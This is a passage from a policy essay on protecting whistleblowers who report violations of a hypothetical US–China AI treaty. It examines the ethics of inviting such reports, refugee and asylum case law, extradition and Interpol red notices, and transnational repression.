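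The comparison is fair as far as the statutes go, but in practice an American defendant would have an independent judge, a lawyer of her choice and newspapers free to take her side. Even so, China has no reason to legalize reports to foreign inspectors while they remain a crime in the United States. Both countries would have to create the exception, preferably before the first meeting.

### Inviting people to take the risk

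The remaining difficulty is ethical. A treaty body that invites Chinese engineers to report would be asking them to risk prison or worse, and it could not protect them. Most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. The engineers' parents might also face retaliation without having agreed to the risk.

The best argument for inviting reports anyway is that the decision belongs to the whistleblower. She may care more about a dangerous AI system than about her own safety, and without a channel she might try something riskier, such as emailing a foreign journalist. The stakes could also be enormous if the forbidden training run produced a system nobody could control.

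A whistleblower's consent means little if she does not understand the danger, and the people running the programme have a reason to play it down. They should tell her plainly that they cannot protect her inside China and that an asylum offer cannot help her until she leaves the country. Large rewards are troubling because they could tempt someone with debts to accept a risk she would otherwise refuse. Approaching a particular engineer unasked would also be wrong, since the contact alone could put her under suspicion.

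UN human rights investigators follow a principle of doing no harm, so they should not interview anyone whom the interview would put in serious danger. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out most reports from Chinese AI projects. A looser version seems more sensible for a treaty body, which could accept reports that people choose to make but encourage reporting only where it can offer some real protection. Routine private meetings come closest to providing that protection, because holding them doesn't reveal which employees reported something.

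A programme might do some good even if nobody used it. A government that fears informants has to confine a secret project to fewer people and watch them more closely, which slows the work. But the government will fear informants only as long as someone might plausibly report, so the deterrent depends on a few people being willing to take the risk.

Inspectors should therefore use sensors, chip records and inspections first and be ready to turn a whistleblower away. If power readings already justify an inspection, an engineer's account may add little to the evidence, and asking her for more could get her imprisoned.

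## Asylum for people who report

Suppose the engineer has left Hangzhou and told the inspectors what she saw. Her visa will expire within weeks, and the Chinese police want her back. Asylum would let her stay because going home would be dangerous. Most countries grant it under the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol, neither of which mentions whistleblowers.

### The refugee definition

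UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, explains the Convention's definition in a handbook that binds no government but that courts often consult. An applicant has to satisfy five requirements:

1. She has a well-founded fear. The fear must be real and the facts must support it, but the harm need not be probable. The US Supreme Court has suggested that a one-in-ten chance can be enough.
2. What she fears is persecution. A threat to life or freedom is serious enough. Losing a job usually isn't, though severe limits on her right to earn a living might be.
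3. The reason for the persecution is her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.
4. She is outside her own country.
5. Her government cannot protect her, or her fear makes her unwilling to ask it. Someone with two nationalities normally has to show this for both countries.

An engineer who reports only after leaving her country can still qualify as a refugee, even if she was in no danger when she left, because UNHCR accepts that people can become refugees through something they do abroad. Officials will ask whether her government is likely to have noticed, so her claim is weaker if the report stayed anonymous than if it leaked. A severe penalty for leaving China without permission can also support her claim, provided she left for political reasons.

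Under the rule of non-refoulement, no state may return a refugee to a place where her life or freedom would be at risk for one of the five reasons, or send her to a third country that would return her there. The rule has exceptions for people who endanger the host country's security or have committed a particularly serious crime there. The UN Convention against Torture separately bans returning anyone to a place where they would face torture, without exceptions and regardless of the torturer's motive. This helps a whistleblower who cannot prove a political reason, but she must show a real risk of torture, and an ordinary prison sentence is not torture.

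Whistleblowers have the most trouble with the second and third requirements. A government will say that it is prosecuting a crime unrelated to anyone's opinions.

### When a report is a political opinion

Dionesio Grava, a Philippine customs officer, exposed smuggling by his superiors three times. After the third time, he testified against one of them, defying that man's orders. He then received death threats, and someone slashed his tyres and poisoned his dog and his pet monkey. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the top American immigration tribunal, called this personal retaliation. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000). It held that exposing corruption is necessarily political when the corruption is "inextricably intertwined with governmental operation", even if the whistleblower has no political theory. It sent the case back for the Board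 to reconsider.

Congress made such claims harder to prove in 2005 by requiring applicants to show that their political opinion was "one central reason" for the harm. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of N-M-* (2011) applied this test to a Colombian woman who worked for a state medical agency. She had refused to falsify statistics and had opposed improper contracts, and anonymous callers threatened to kill her and her son. An immigration judge granted her asylum, but the Board sent the case back because it was not convinced that her opinions were a central reason for the calls. Officials may retaliate only for revenge or to protect a profitable fraud, and not because of the whistleblower's political opinion.

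The Board told immigration judges to consider three things: whether the person did anything that looked like opposition to corruption, whether there is evidence that this opposition motivated the persecutor, and how widespread the corruption is and how high it reaches. To show the persecutor's motive, the engineer would need something like a police statement calling her a traitor or an enemy of the party. The reach of the corruption should help her a great deal, because officials in Beijing ordered the run. Her own motives matter less, since the Board accepts that someone who reported out of spite can still qualify if the persecutor took the report as political.

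An American ruling about a Chinese worker is also encouraging. Ruqiang Yu led a team at a state-run aircraft factory in Shanghai that was corruptly withholding his workers' wages. He was jailed after his attempts to alert officials were discovered, and he later lost his job. The Board rejected his claim because it considered the corruption "aberrational". The Second Circuit found that the Board had not considered the full context of his opposition. According to The Insightful Immigration Blog (2012), that court asks whether the persecutor wanted to suppress "a challenge to the governing institution" or was acting out of isolated greed.

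Canadian law is more generous. Alexander Klinko, a Ukrainian importer, joined five other businessmen in a formal complaint about corrupt officials. Afterwards attackers beat him and damaged his property, and he was arrested for interrogation. The refugee board found that his complaint did not express a political opinion, because Ukraine opposed corruption and had convicted 9,000 officials of economic crimes in 1996. The Federal Court of Canada's appeal judges rejected this reasoning in *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000), since an opinion can be political even if the government agrees with it. In Canada it is enough that the opinion is on a matter in which the state "may be engaged", which would easily include a hidden training run.

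European law goes furthest. In *P.I. v Migracijos departamentas* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a foreign businessman who had applied for asylum in Lithuania. He had paid $690,000 for shares in a deal with a company whose owner had links to his home country's intelligence services. He never got the shares, and when he asked for his money back, the owner had him prosecuted. The court held that even defending one's own financial interests can express a political opinion, if the persecutors see it as resistance to them or their methods. A regulation replaced the EU directive that the court was interpreting in mid-2026, but the new definition of political opinion is essentially the same.

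The nearest precedent for a report to a treaty body is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nigyar Rauf Kaza Ahmedbekova, Rauf Emin Ogla Ahmedbekov v Zamestnik-predsedatel* (2018). Ahmedbekova had helped bring a complaint against her country, Azerbaijan, to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court of Justice said that officials must treat her involvement as a political opinion if there are good grounds to fear that Azerbaijan would see it as dissent and might retaliate. The same reasoning should apply to someone who tells an international inspectorate that her government is breaking a treaty.

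### Reports about private companies

People who report on companies do worse. Otgonbayar Lkhagvasuren worked for a private drinks company in Mongolia. After it fired him, he joined a consumer group and publicly accused the company of selling unsafe alcohol. He told the American authorities that he had seen officials meeting the company's director for no good reason. He lost his asylum case, according to FindLaw's *Otgonbayar Lkhagvasuren v. Loretta E. Lynch* (2016), because he could not connect the company's conduct, or the threats to his family, to the government, which later publicly opposed the company's practices.

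There are two reasons for this pattern. A company that threatens a former employee is usually protecting its profits, so her opinions are not the reason for the harm. And if the government is honest, she can ask it for protection, so she fails the fifth requirement. An engineer whose company was deceiving the state as well as the inspectors would therefore probably not be a refugee. Her asylum claim would be much stronger if the government had taken part in the deception, though almost everything else about her position would be worse.

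*P.I.* narrows the gap in Europe because it covers private persecutors whose corrupt links to the state let them misuse the criminal law. This could matter for whistleblowers at AI companies, since a large developer may have close ties to officials even when it isn't acting on government orders. The whistleblower would still need evidence of those ties.

### Prosecution under a secrets law

UNHCR's handbook describes a refugee as a victim or potential victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". Someone who breaks an ordinary law for political reasons is not a refugee merely because she faces the normal punishment. But the handbook recognizes several situations in which prosecution becomes persecution:

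- The punishment is excessive or arbitrary.
- The law itself violates human rights standards.
- The authorities apply a legitimate law in a discriminatory way.
- The charge is a pretext for punishing the person's opinions.

The handbook suggests that officials compare the foreign law with their own. For secrecy offences, this comparison helps the applicant's home government, because Britain and the United States also allow life sentences. A British official who judged the Chinese law by its maximum sentence might see nothing unusual about it.

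Her better arguments concern how the law works in practice. She could point to closed trials, party control of the courts and the power to classify evidence after it has been disclosed. Under the handbook, officials can also refer to human rights treaties, and in Europe they could ask whether the six criteria from *Guja* would have protected her. If so, prison looks like punishment for legitimate speech. Her strongest argument is that China would be punishing her for telling inspectors something it had promised to tell them itself, though no court seems to have decided an asylum claim on this ground.

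An American engineer who fled to Canada would have much more trouble getting asylum. She could face the same maximum sentence, but in an independent court. Canadian officials might accept that her report was political and still find that she was fleeing a lawful prosecution.

### People who took part in the violation

Some of the best witnesses will have worked on the forbidden run. Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excludes people from protection, even if they are in danger, if they have committed war crimes, crimes against humanity or crimes against peace, if they committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived, or if they are guilty of acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. Officials need only "serious reasons for considering" that a person is guilty of one of these, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

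Most engineers who worked on a training run would probably not be excluded from refugee status. UNHCR says that a "serious" crime must be a capital crime or a very grave one, and that the clause on UN principles appears to concern people in positions of power. A minister who ordered the run might be excluded, but a technician who maintained the cooling system would not be. This could change if the system had killed people, or if countries made forbidden training a grave offence. The MIRI draft requires its members to punish forbidden research, so it could accidentally exclude some of the people it promises asylum to.

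The disclosure itself can also cause problems, because her government may call it theft. The handbook's factors for deciding whether a crime was political are a genuine political motive rather than personal gain, a direct connection between the act and its political aim, and proportionality. Copying a few log entries for inspectors would meet this test, but taking the model weights and asking for money might not. This is another reason for treaty negotiators to be careful with rewards.

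A treaty could solve most of this with an amnesty. Under the handbook, an amnesty after a conviction creates a presumption that the crime no longer excludes the person from refugee status. Members could grant an amnesty to anyone who reported a run they had worked on, except those who had ordered the run or knowingly helped to kill people.

### Getting to a country that grants asylum

UNHCR allows no exceptions to the rule that refugees must be outside their own country. An engineer in Hangzhou who reports violations, for example, cannot apply for refugee status from there. If she leaves, the first place she reaches may not be bound by the Refugee Convention. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not joined it, and China has never extended it to Hong Kong.

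Some countries issue humanitarian visas, which let a person travel legally and apply for protection on arrival, but nobody has a general right to one. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law does not oblige member states to issue visas for this purpose. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear the case of a Syrian family whom Belgium had refused visas. It found that applying at an embassy in Beirut had not brought them under Belgium's jurisdiction. An engineer leaving China would also have to pass exit controls, where a humanitarian visa in her passport would make the officers suspicious, so a business or student visa would be safer to carry.

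A whistleblower who enters a foreign embassy in her own country does not become a refugee, because, as UNHCR points out, she is still on her country's territory. The police may not enter without permission, but the host government does not have to let her leave the country. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, the former police chief of Chongqing, went to the American consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats that the wife of the city's party leader had murdered a British businessman. He left after about a day, and Chinese officials took him away. A court later sentenced him to 15 years for several crimes, including defection. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, stayed in Ecuador's London embassy for nearly seven years, until Ecuador withdrew its protection and let the British police in to arrest him.

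### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden's case shows how much depends on where a person is. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave journalists a large archive of secret documents about surveillance. American prosecutors charged him with theft and with offences under sections 793 and 798. The United States cancelled his passport on 22 June. The next day he flew to Moscow, planning to change planes for Latin America, but spent 39 days in the airport's transit zone.

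In 2013 Edward Snowden asked about 20 countries for asylum. Several replied that he had to be on their territory to apply. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela were willing to take him, but he had no safe way to get there. In early July several European countries closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because they suspected that Snowden was on board, and it had to land in Vienna. Russia gave him temporary asylum on 1 August and citizenship in 2022.

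The result served nobody well, except perhaps Russia. Snowden avoided an American prison, but his critics could cite his refuge in Moscow as evidence that he was a spy. The engineer would have a better asylum claim than Snowden, because he gave documents to journalists and disclosed far more than one violation. But she could also be stranded if her government cancelled her passport while she was travelling.

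In June 2015 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments, called on governments to grant asylum to whistleblowers threatened with retaliation at home, as far as national law allowed. It also asked the United States to let Snowden return without facing charges that allowed no public-interest defence. That October the European Parliament voted by 285 to 281 to ask EU members to drop any charges against him and protect him from extradition. Neither vote was binding, and no EU country took him in. Russia, which had done so in 2013, was the only Council of Europe member to take him in.

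European governments were unwilling to offend an ally, and they would be just as unwilling if an American AI engineer asked for asylum. EU members have also agreed in a protocol to treat one another as safe countries, so a French engineer would have very little chance of asylum in Germany.

### Asylum in the United States in 2026

The United States would be an obvious place for a Chinese engineer to seek asylum, and its case law gives her a reasonable claim, but current conditions make the choice riskier. She would have to describe her report and her fears in detail and trust officials to keep the file from her government. American regulations forbid officials to tell a foreign government that someone has applied for asylum.

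A lawsuit filed on 7 July 2026 by the Iranian American Legal Defense Fund and the Public Citizen Litigation Group alleges that US officials broke this rule for Iranians. *Lawsuit says US illegally shared confidential information on Iranian asylum seekers* (Riddle, 2026) describes the complaint, which says that the State Department arranged monthly meetings with Iranian officials through the Pakistani embassy from March 2025 and passed on details of asylum applications, including those of Christian converts and people who had joined the 2022 protests. The complaint also alleges that immigration officers forced detained applicants to meet an Iranian official who knew a great deal about their cases, and that the sharing continued after the United States and Iran went to war in February 2026.

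Hallas (2026) reports in *DHS gave Iran sensitive information about asylum-seekers* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) denied the claims and said it had used only "established protocols". Later in July, the Legal Defense Fund asked the court to bar any further sharing (ABC News, *Group seeks to bar US from sharing info about asylum seekers*, 2026). In October the judge, Ana Reyes, threatened contempt proceedings against anyone who violated her orders. *Trump Shared Details of Iranian Asylum Seekers With their Regime* (Executive Watch, 2026), a commentary hostile to the administration, describes two attempts in November to deport Iranians through Pakistan. ICE called off the first flight after the detainees had boarded, and the second turned back in the air, reportedly because Pakistan refused to accept it.

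The allegation that officials shared files remains unproven. If they did share them with a country the United States was bombing, an engineer could hardly rely on them to keep her file from China, with which Washington has much more to trade. Suspicion alone could stop insiders from applying for asylum.

An engineer who flew to a conference in San Francisco on a business visa and then asked for asylum could also lose that visa. In August 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US administration was preparing to revoke the business and tourist visas of up to 200,000 people who had sought asylum. The plan covered visas issued between 2016 and 2026. Techdirt, a technology news site that strongly opposes the plan, says it would not necessarily lead to immediate deportations but could leave people without lawful status while their claims were pending. The engineer would normally have to apply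 for asylum within a year of arriving.

Whistleblowers who win protection might later lose it. The Department of Homeland Security has made a rule to speed up the revocation of refugee status, but a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily halted it, according to Law360's *Judge Pauses Rule Speeding Up Refugee Status Terminations*. American courts are still restraining the government in these cases, but an insider deciding whether to report cannot know how they will rule in the next one.

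### A new status or a presumption?

The MIRI draft's promise of asylum probably does not require an amendment to the Refugee Convention, although Scher and colleagues thought it might. *Ahmedbekova* and the other cases show that the existing definition of a refugee can cover people who report to an international body. Seeking an amendment could also be dangerous, because the United States urged other governments in September 2025 to narrow the right to asylum, and a negotiation to add whistleblowers might end up excluding other people.

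It would be simpler for members of the AI treaty to agree to presume that a report to its inspectors is a political opinion, and that any later prosecution or threat is persecution for that opinion, unless there is good evidence to the contrary. UNHCR already accepts a similar presumption for groups who flee together, treating each member as a refugee unless there is evidence to the contrary. That practice exists because officials cannot interview everyone in an emergency, so it is only a partial precedent. The treaty's presumption would help most in the United States, where proving the persecutor's motive is the hardest part of the claim.

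Some people would send in a report just to get asylum. European officials may already consider whether an applicant acted abroad mainly to create a claim. The treaty body could also confirm, in confidence, that it had received a report from someone with real access to the facts, without waiting for an inspection to verify the report. Under the MIRI draft, keeping this confidential would require an exception to the rule that everything goes to the US and Chinese governments.

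A presumption would do little for the American engineer in Canada, because Canadian officials could cite the American courts as evidence that she would get a fair trial. She needs a separate residence permit, which any member could grant to a person facing punishment for a report the treaty protects. To grant it, Canada would only have to say that both countries had agreed not to punish such reports, without accusing the United States of persecution. The draft's reference to "humanitarian protection" leaves room for such a permit, but people who qualify should have a right to it rather than depend on a member's discretion.

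A presumption or a permit does not help a whistleblower leave China. The draft's safe-conduct documents would let her board a plane and enter another member state after her government had cancelled her passport. They would have solved this problem for Edward Snowden when he was stranded in the Moscow airport, but they would not get a whistleblower past a Chinese exit ban. Members should issue the documents quickly and in more than one capital, so that her safety does not depend on one government's immigration policy.

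## Extradition, Interpol notices and pursuit abroad

Suppose Canada has granted asylum to the engineer from Hangzhou, and a year later she changes planes in Bangkok. Thailand has an extradition treaty with China and has not joined the Refugee Convention. Thai police could arrest her at China's request, and her Canadian papers would not oblige a Thai court to release her.

### How an extradition request proceeds

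Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect or convict to another country. The requesting state sends a warrant and a description of the alleged crime, usually under a treaty. If it believes the person may flee, it can request a provisional arrest before sending these documents. A judge then checks whether the request meets the legal conditions, but does not decide whether the person is guilty. In many countries a minister makes the final decision and can refuse extradition even if the courts have approved it.

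One condition is dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Some courts ask whether giving away Chinese secrets would break their own law. Often it would not, because secrecy statutes mostly protect a state's own secrets. Other courts substitute their own government for China's, and the condition is then usually met because nearly every country punishes people who give its secrets to outsiders. The engineer could therefore defeat extradition on this ground in some countries but not in others.

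The political offence exception lets a state refuse extradition for crimes against another state's political order. Courts usually treat treason and espionage as purely political because the state is the only victim. For ordinary crimes with a political motive, English and American judges have traditionally required a link to an uprising or a similar struggle for power. An engineer who copied logs could not show such a link. Computer crime and trade secret theft have private victims, so the exception rarely covers them.

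The political offence exception has protected a whistleblower wanted by a democracy. David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, told a newspaper about the agency's secret work. French police arrested him in August 1998 at Britain's request. He spent more than three months in prison before a Paris court ruled that his alleged offence was political.

European law has since narrowed the political offence exception. The European arrest warrant, which replaced extradition between EU members, does not include it. The warrant also removes the dual-criminality check for 32 types of serious crime, including computer crime but not espionage. Britain left the exception out of its Extradition Act 2003, although its treaty with the United States still includes it. Julian Assange's lawyers relied on the treaty, but an English judge ruled in January 2021 that only the Act applied,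 and in March 2024 the High Court refused him permission to appeal on that point.

| Charge | Political offence? | Dual criminality? |
|---|---|---|
| Treason, espionage | Usually | Depends how the court makes the comparison |
| Economic espionage | Uncertain | Fails if the host country has no similar crime |
| Theft of trade secrets | Rarely | Often met |
| Computer crime | Rarely | Usually met |
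| Bribery, extortion, fraud | Almost never | Nearly always met |

A government that wants someone back can choose a charge that makes extradition more likely. China could leave state secrets out of its request and accuse the engineer of stealing her employer's data or taking a bribe. Under the rule of specialty, a state may try a surrendered person only for the offences that the surrender covered, so China could not lawfully add a treason charge later. If it did so anyway once she was in a Chinese prison, Thailand could do little more than protest.

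Human-rights bars to extradition are harder to get around because they depend on what would happen to the person, whatever the charge. European states may not surrender anyone who faces a real risk of torture, execution or a flagrantly unfair trial. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against extraditing a man whom China wanted for telecoms fraud. It considered ill-treatment in Chinese detention so widespread that he did not have to show he would be singled out. The ruling makes extradition to China very difficult from any country under the court's jurisdiction, but an American engineer facing trial at home could not make the same argument.

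Refugee status also bars extradition in some places. *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), by the European Criminal Bar Association, a group of defence lawyers, says that an EU member may not extradite a refugee to her country of origin if another member has recognized her as a refugee and has not revoked that status. No such rule applies between Canada and Thailand.

### Hervé Falciani

Spain twice refused to surrender Hervé Falciani, a French-Italian computer analyst at HSBC in Geneva. In 2008 he gave French tax authorities information on thousands of clients, according to DW, and France passed it on to other governments. Switzerland wanted him for obtaining data without authorization, industrial espionage, and breaking trade and banking secrecy, according to IBTimes UK's *Switzerland Fails in Bid to Extradite HSBC Tax Whistleblower Herve Falciani*.

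Spanish police arrested Falciani, a former HSBC employee, in 2012. Spain's National Court rejected Switzerland's extradition request in May 2013 because the charges did not correspond to crimes in Spain. The court added that two of the charges, revealing secrets and breaching client confidentiality, could not be used to protect suspected illegal activity, according to Fox News' *Spain refuses to hand over to Switzerland ex-HSBC worker* (2015).

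In November 2015 a Swiss court convicted him in his absence of aggravated economic espionage under article 273, which a Basel court had also used against Stanley Adams, and sentenced him to five years in prison. Police arrested him again in Madrid in April 2018. While he waited for a decision, he had to surrender his passport, report to the court every week and ask permission to leave town.

On 18 September 2018, Spain's National Court again refused to extradite Herve Falciani to Switzerland. The new request was identical to the one it had rejected in 2013, according to Peters & Peters' *Madrid court rejects Swiss request for the extradition of whistleblower Herve Falciani* (2018). The judges found the Swiss crime substantially different from the closest Spanish one, disclosure of secrets (The Local's *Spain rejects extraditing 'Swiss Leaks' whistelblower, Herve Falciani*). They also said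 Falciani had not revealed any secrets because he had shared the data only with authorities, the Associated Press reported.

That last reason would greatly help someone who had reported only to treaty inspectors. But European governments were already using Falciani's data to find tax evaders, so a Spanish court may have been more sympathetic to him than a court in a country that had gained nothing from it. The ruling also protects him only in Spain.

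### Jonathan Taylor

Jonathan Taylor was a British lawyer for SBM Offshore, a Dutch oil-services company with offices in Monaco. In 2012 he revealed that the company had paid bribes to win contracts. His evidence led to $800 million in fines, according to Peters & Peters' *Croatian Supreme Court upholds British whistleblower's extradition to Monaco* (2021).

Croatian police arrested Taylor at Dubrovnik airport at the end of July 2020, when he arrived for a family holiday. Monaco had requested a red notice, an Interpol request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest someone. Monaco wanted to question him about claims that he had demanded money to keep quiet. He denied the claims, and Monaco never charged him (BBC News' *Jonathan Taylor*).

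Interpol deleted the notice while he was still in Croatia, but Croatian courts were by then considering Monaco's extradition request and would not let him leave. In May 2021 the Supreme Court approved his extradition, although it recognized that he was a whistleblower. ECPMF's *Urgent letter to Croatian Minister of Justice* (2021), an appeal by press-freedom groups, pointed out that he had cooperated with law enforcement in seven jurisdictions and that the decision was now up to the minister, Ivan Malenica. Malenica refused the request on 7 July 2021, more than 11 months after the arrest, according to MFRR's *UK whistleblower Jonathan Taylor released from extradition hell* (2021).

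The usual legal protections did little for Taylor. Demanding money for silence is a crime almost everywhere and is hard to describe as political. The EU Whistleblower Directive also helped little, because member states had until December 2021 to put it into national law. A minister freed him under pressure from campaigners and British MPs, but a whistleblower with fewer supporters could not count on the same outcome.

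### Red notices, diffusions and messages

Interpol, which has 196 member countries, cannot arrest anyone. It passes requests between national police forces, and each country decides what legal effect a request has. Some countries treat a red notice as enough grounds for arrest. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024) defines two less formal channels that police can also use.

| Channel | Recipients | Does Interpol review it first? |
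|---|---|---|
| Red notice | All member countries | Yes |
| Diffusion | Countries the sender chooses | No; the e-mail arrives first, with a warning |
| Message | Countries the sender chooses | No; Interpol's databases normally hold no record of it |

Interpol's reviewers apply two articles of its constitution. Article 2 requires Interpol to act in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and article 3 forbids activities "of a political, military, religious or racial character". Interpol generally regards treason and espionage as political, so a request to arrest the engineer for either should fail. But the *Repository* makes clear that Interpol does not weigh evidence or decide who is guilty, so a false charge of an ordinary crime such as fraud can pass review if nothing else about the case raises suspicion.

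If the reviewers reject a request under article 2 or 3, the country is not allowed to pursue the matter further through Interpol. But it can keep the person on its own wanted list and contact other police forces directly, as INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* acknowledges.

Interpol issued a record 15,548 red notices in 2024, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of INTERPOL Red Notices issued*. It refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, 54% more than in 2023. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* breaks these down: 111 failed under article 2, 194 under article 3 and 2,157 for other reasons, such as missing information. So at most about one in eight involved human rights or politics. The review team has only 45 people, according to *Collaboration and Resistance*, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's (2026) report for the American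 research group Freedom House. That is roughly 345 new red notices a year per person, not counting diffusions or older files.

### Getting a notice removed

Anyone can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), an independent body, whether Interpol holds data on them and request its deletion. The commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). It is supposed to answer access requests within four months and deletion requests within nine. In 2024, about 70% of access requests and 30% of deletion requests took longer (Grossman Young & Hammond, *CCF Announces 2026 Session Dates*, 2026).

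The procedure also favours governments. The ECBA complains that applicants normally see the requesting country's arguments only in the final decision, when it is too late to answer them. An unfair procedure could expose Interpol to challenges to its immunity from national courts. *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, June 2026) urges member countries to turn down a proposed agreement on Interpol's immunities, arguing that it would help autocracies persecute exiles.

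Winning an extradition case does not necessarily remove the notice. The commission may delete it if a court refused extradition on human-rights grounds, but not if the court refused for lack of dual criminality, because another country might still extradite the person. Someone who won on the same ground as Falciani could therefore still be arrested in another country.

Refugees are better off because Interpol normally deletes notices requested by their countries of origin once it knows about their status. The ECBA welcomes this policy but says it does not clearly cover people whose asylum claims are pending, people with other forms of humanitarian protection, or former refugees who have become citizens. Interpol may also send the accusing government's information to the country that granted asylum, which could put pressure on that country to reconsider. The engineer should therefore probably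 stay in the country where she claimed asylum until her claim succeeds.

### Misuse and Interpol's reply

In January 2026 the BBC and the French news site Disclose published findings from thousands of internal files that an Interpol whistleblower had leaked. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 red notices were in circulation and that fewer than 10% were public, so many people learn of theirs only at an airport or during a police check. Russia had the most active notices in September 2024, with 4,817, followed by Peru and Tajikistan (JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*). China ranked seventh.

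The commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024, and nearly half broke Interpol's rules. Many bad requests had therefore passed the first review. The share of abusive notices among all Russian notices may be lower, because people with strong cases and good lawyers are the most likely to complain. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan add that Interpol approved 90% of Russian requests even after it introduced extra checks following the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to Disclose, Interpol has since lifted those measures.

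Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations misunderstood its system or contained factual errors. It has a point that its safeguards stop a lot, since its own reviewers found the 2,462 bad requests. Interpol did not explain in its reply why it relaxed the checks on Russia, and Disclose says Interpol did not answer its request for comment.

Other channels are even easier to misuse. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* describes Russian police using messages to look for exiles. After rule changes in November 2025, Interpol's headquarters will generally learn of abuse in such messages only if someone copies headquarters in or the commission gets a tip, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (2026). In August 2024, police stopped Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, at the border between Albania and Greece because Belarus had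 reported her car as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

On 3 December 2026 Interpol's General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong, endorsed a unified global framework for catching fugitives (LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026)). It was also due to fill all seven seats on the commission, where current terms end in March 2027, according to INTERPOL (2026). How well the elected members resist pressure from governments will matter a great deal to exiles.

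### Pursuit outside the law

A government that cannot get someone back through the courts may try other methods. Transnational repression is a government's pursuit of its critics abroad through threats, violence, legal tools or pressure on their families. Israel's abduction of the whistleblower Vanunu from Italy is an old example.

Alexander Litvinenko, an officer of Russia's FSB, publicly accused his superiors in 1998 of ordering a murder. Two years later he fled to Britain, which gave him asylum. He died in London in November 2006 after two men poisoned him with radioactive polonium. A British inquiry concluded in 2016 that the FSB had probably directed the killing.

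Governments can combine several methods against one person. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with asylum in Canada, worked with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In 2018 Saudi authorities arrested two of Abdulaziz's brothers, and researchers at the University of Toronto concluded that a Saudi operator had infected his phone with spyware that could read his messages. That October, Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul, where he had gone for a document he needed to marry. Spyware would be especially dangerous for the engineer because it could also expose former colleagues who were still talking to her.

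Cancelling a passport is simpler and can strand a traveller, as happened to Snowden. A recognized refugee can avoid this by using a travel document from her host country, which also means she does not have to visit her own country's consulate.

In Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded 126 incidents that year, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have been involved since 2014, 30 of them in 2025. The report names China, Vietnam and Russia as the worst offenders in 2025. Armed men briefly abducted one victim, the Tanzanian whistleblower and activist Maria Sarungi Tsehai, in Nairobi in January 2025 and tried to get into her phone.

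The true numbers are certainly higher, because the count covers only direct, physical incidents. It would not normally include spyware on a phone or a police visit to someone's parents. It also leaves out people still in US immigration detention and people deported from the US whose fate is unknown. Annual changes mean little, because a single event, such as Thailand's deportation of 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025, can make up much of a year's total.

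Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up 77% of the 2025 incidents, and at least 11 of them involved Interpol. In most such cases, officials of the host country detained or deported the person. Choosing the right country is therefore probably more important for the engineer than having a bodyguard.

### What governments have done since 2025

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 called transnational repression a threat to national security as well as human rights. They promised better monitoring and more support for likely targets. That November the European Parliament urged EU members to coordinate their data and impose sanctions on those responsible, but neither text is binding.

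Britain has trained police, set up a task force and published advice for people who think they are targets. But attacks have continued. In December 2025 a man assaulted a former adviser to Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister of Pakistan, outside the adviser's home in Britain. Police protection can work when officers have a specific warning. In October 2025 French police moved a Russian activist between safe houses until they had arrested the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note, however, that few people get that level of help.

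To put pressure on countries that send people back, the United States announced visa restrictions in March 2025 on Thai officials responsible for deporting the Uyghurs. Members of an AI treaty could impose similar restrictions on officials in any country who hand over someone who has reported a violation.

### What an AI treaty could add

An AI treaty could oblige members to refuse extradition for anything that was part of a protected report, whatever the requesting state called the crime. If a state brought a different charge after the report, it would have to produce independent evidence, preferably from before the report. This rule would have helped Taylor. The host country could try serious ordinary crimes, such as assault, in its own courts, so the clause would not let a violent person avoid prosecution.

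Treaties already settle in advance whether some offences count as political. The 1997 UN convention on terrorist bombings bars its members from treating bombings as political offences when they consider extradition. An AI treaty would instead require members to treat disclosures to its inspectors as political offences. Members would also have to change their extradition statutes, or a British judge could ignore this requirement, as one did with a similar clause in Assange's case. One member's refusal to extradite should bind the others, because a person may otherwise have to fight the same request again in each country she enters, even within the EU.

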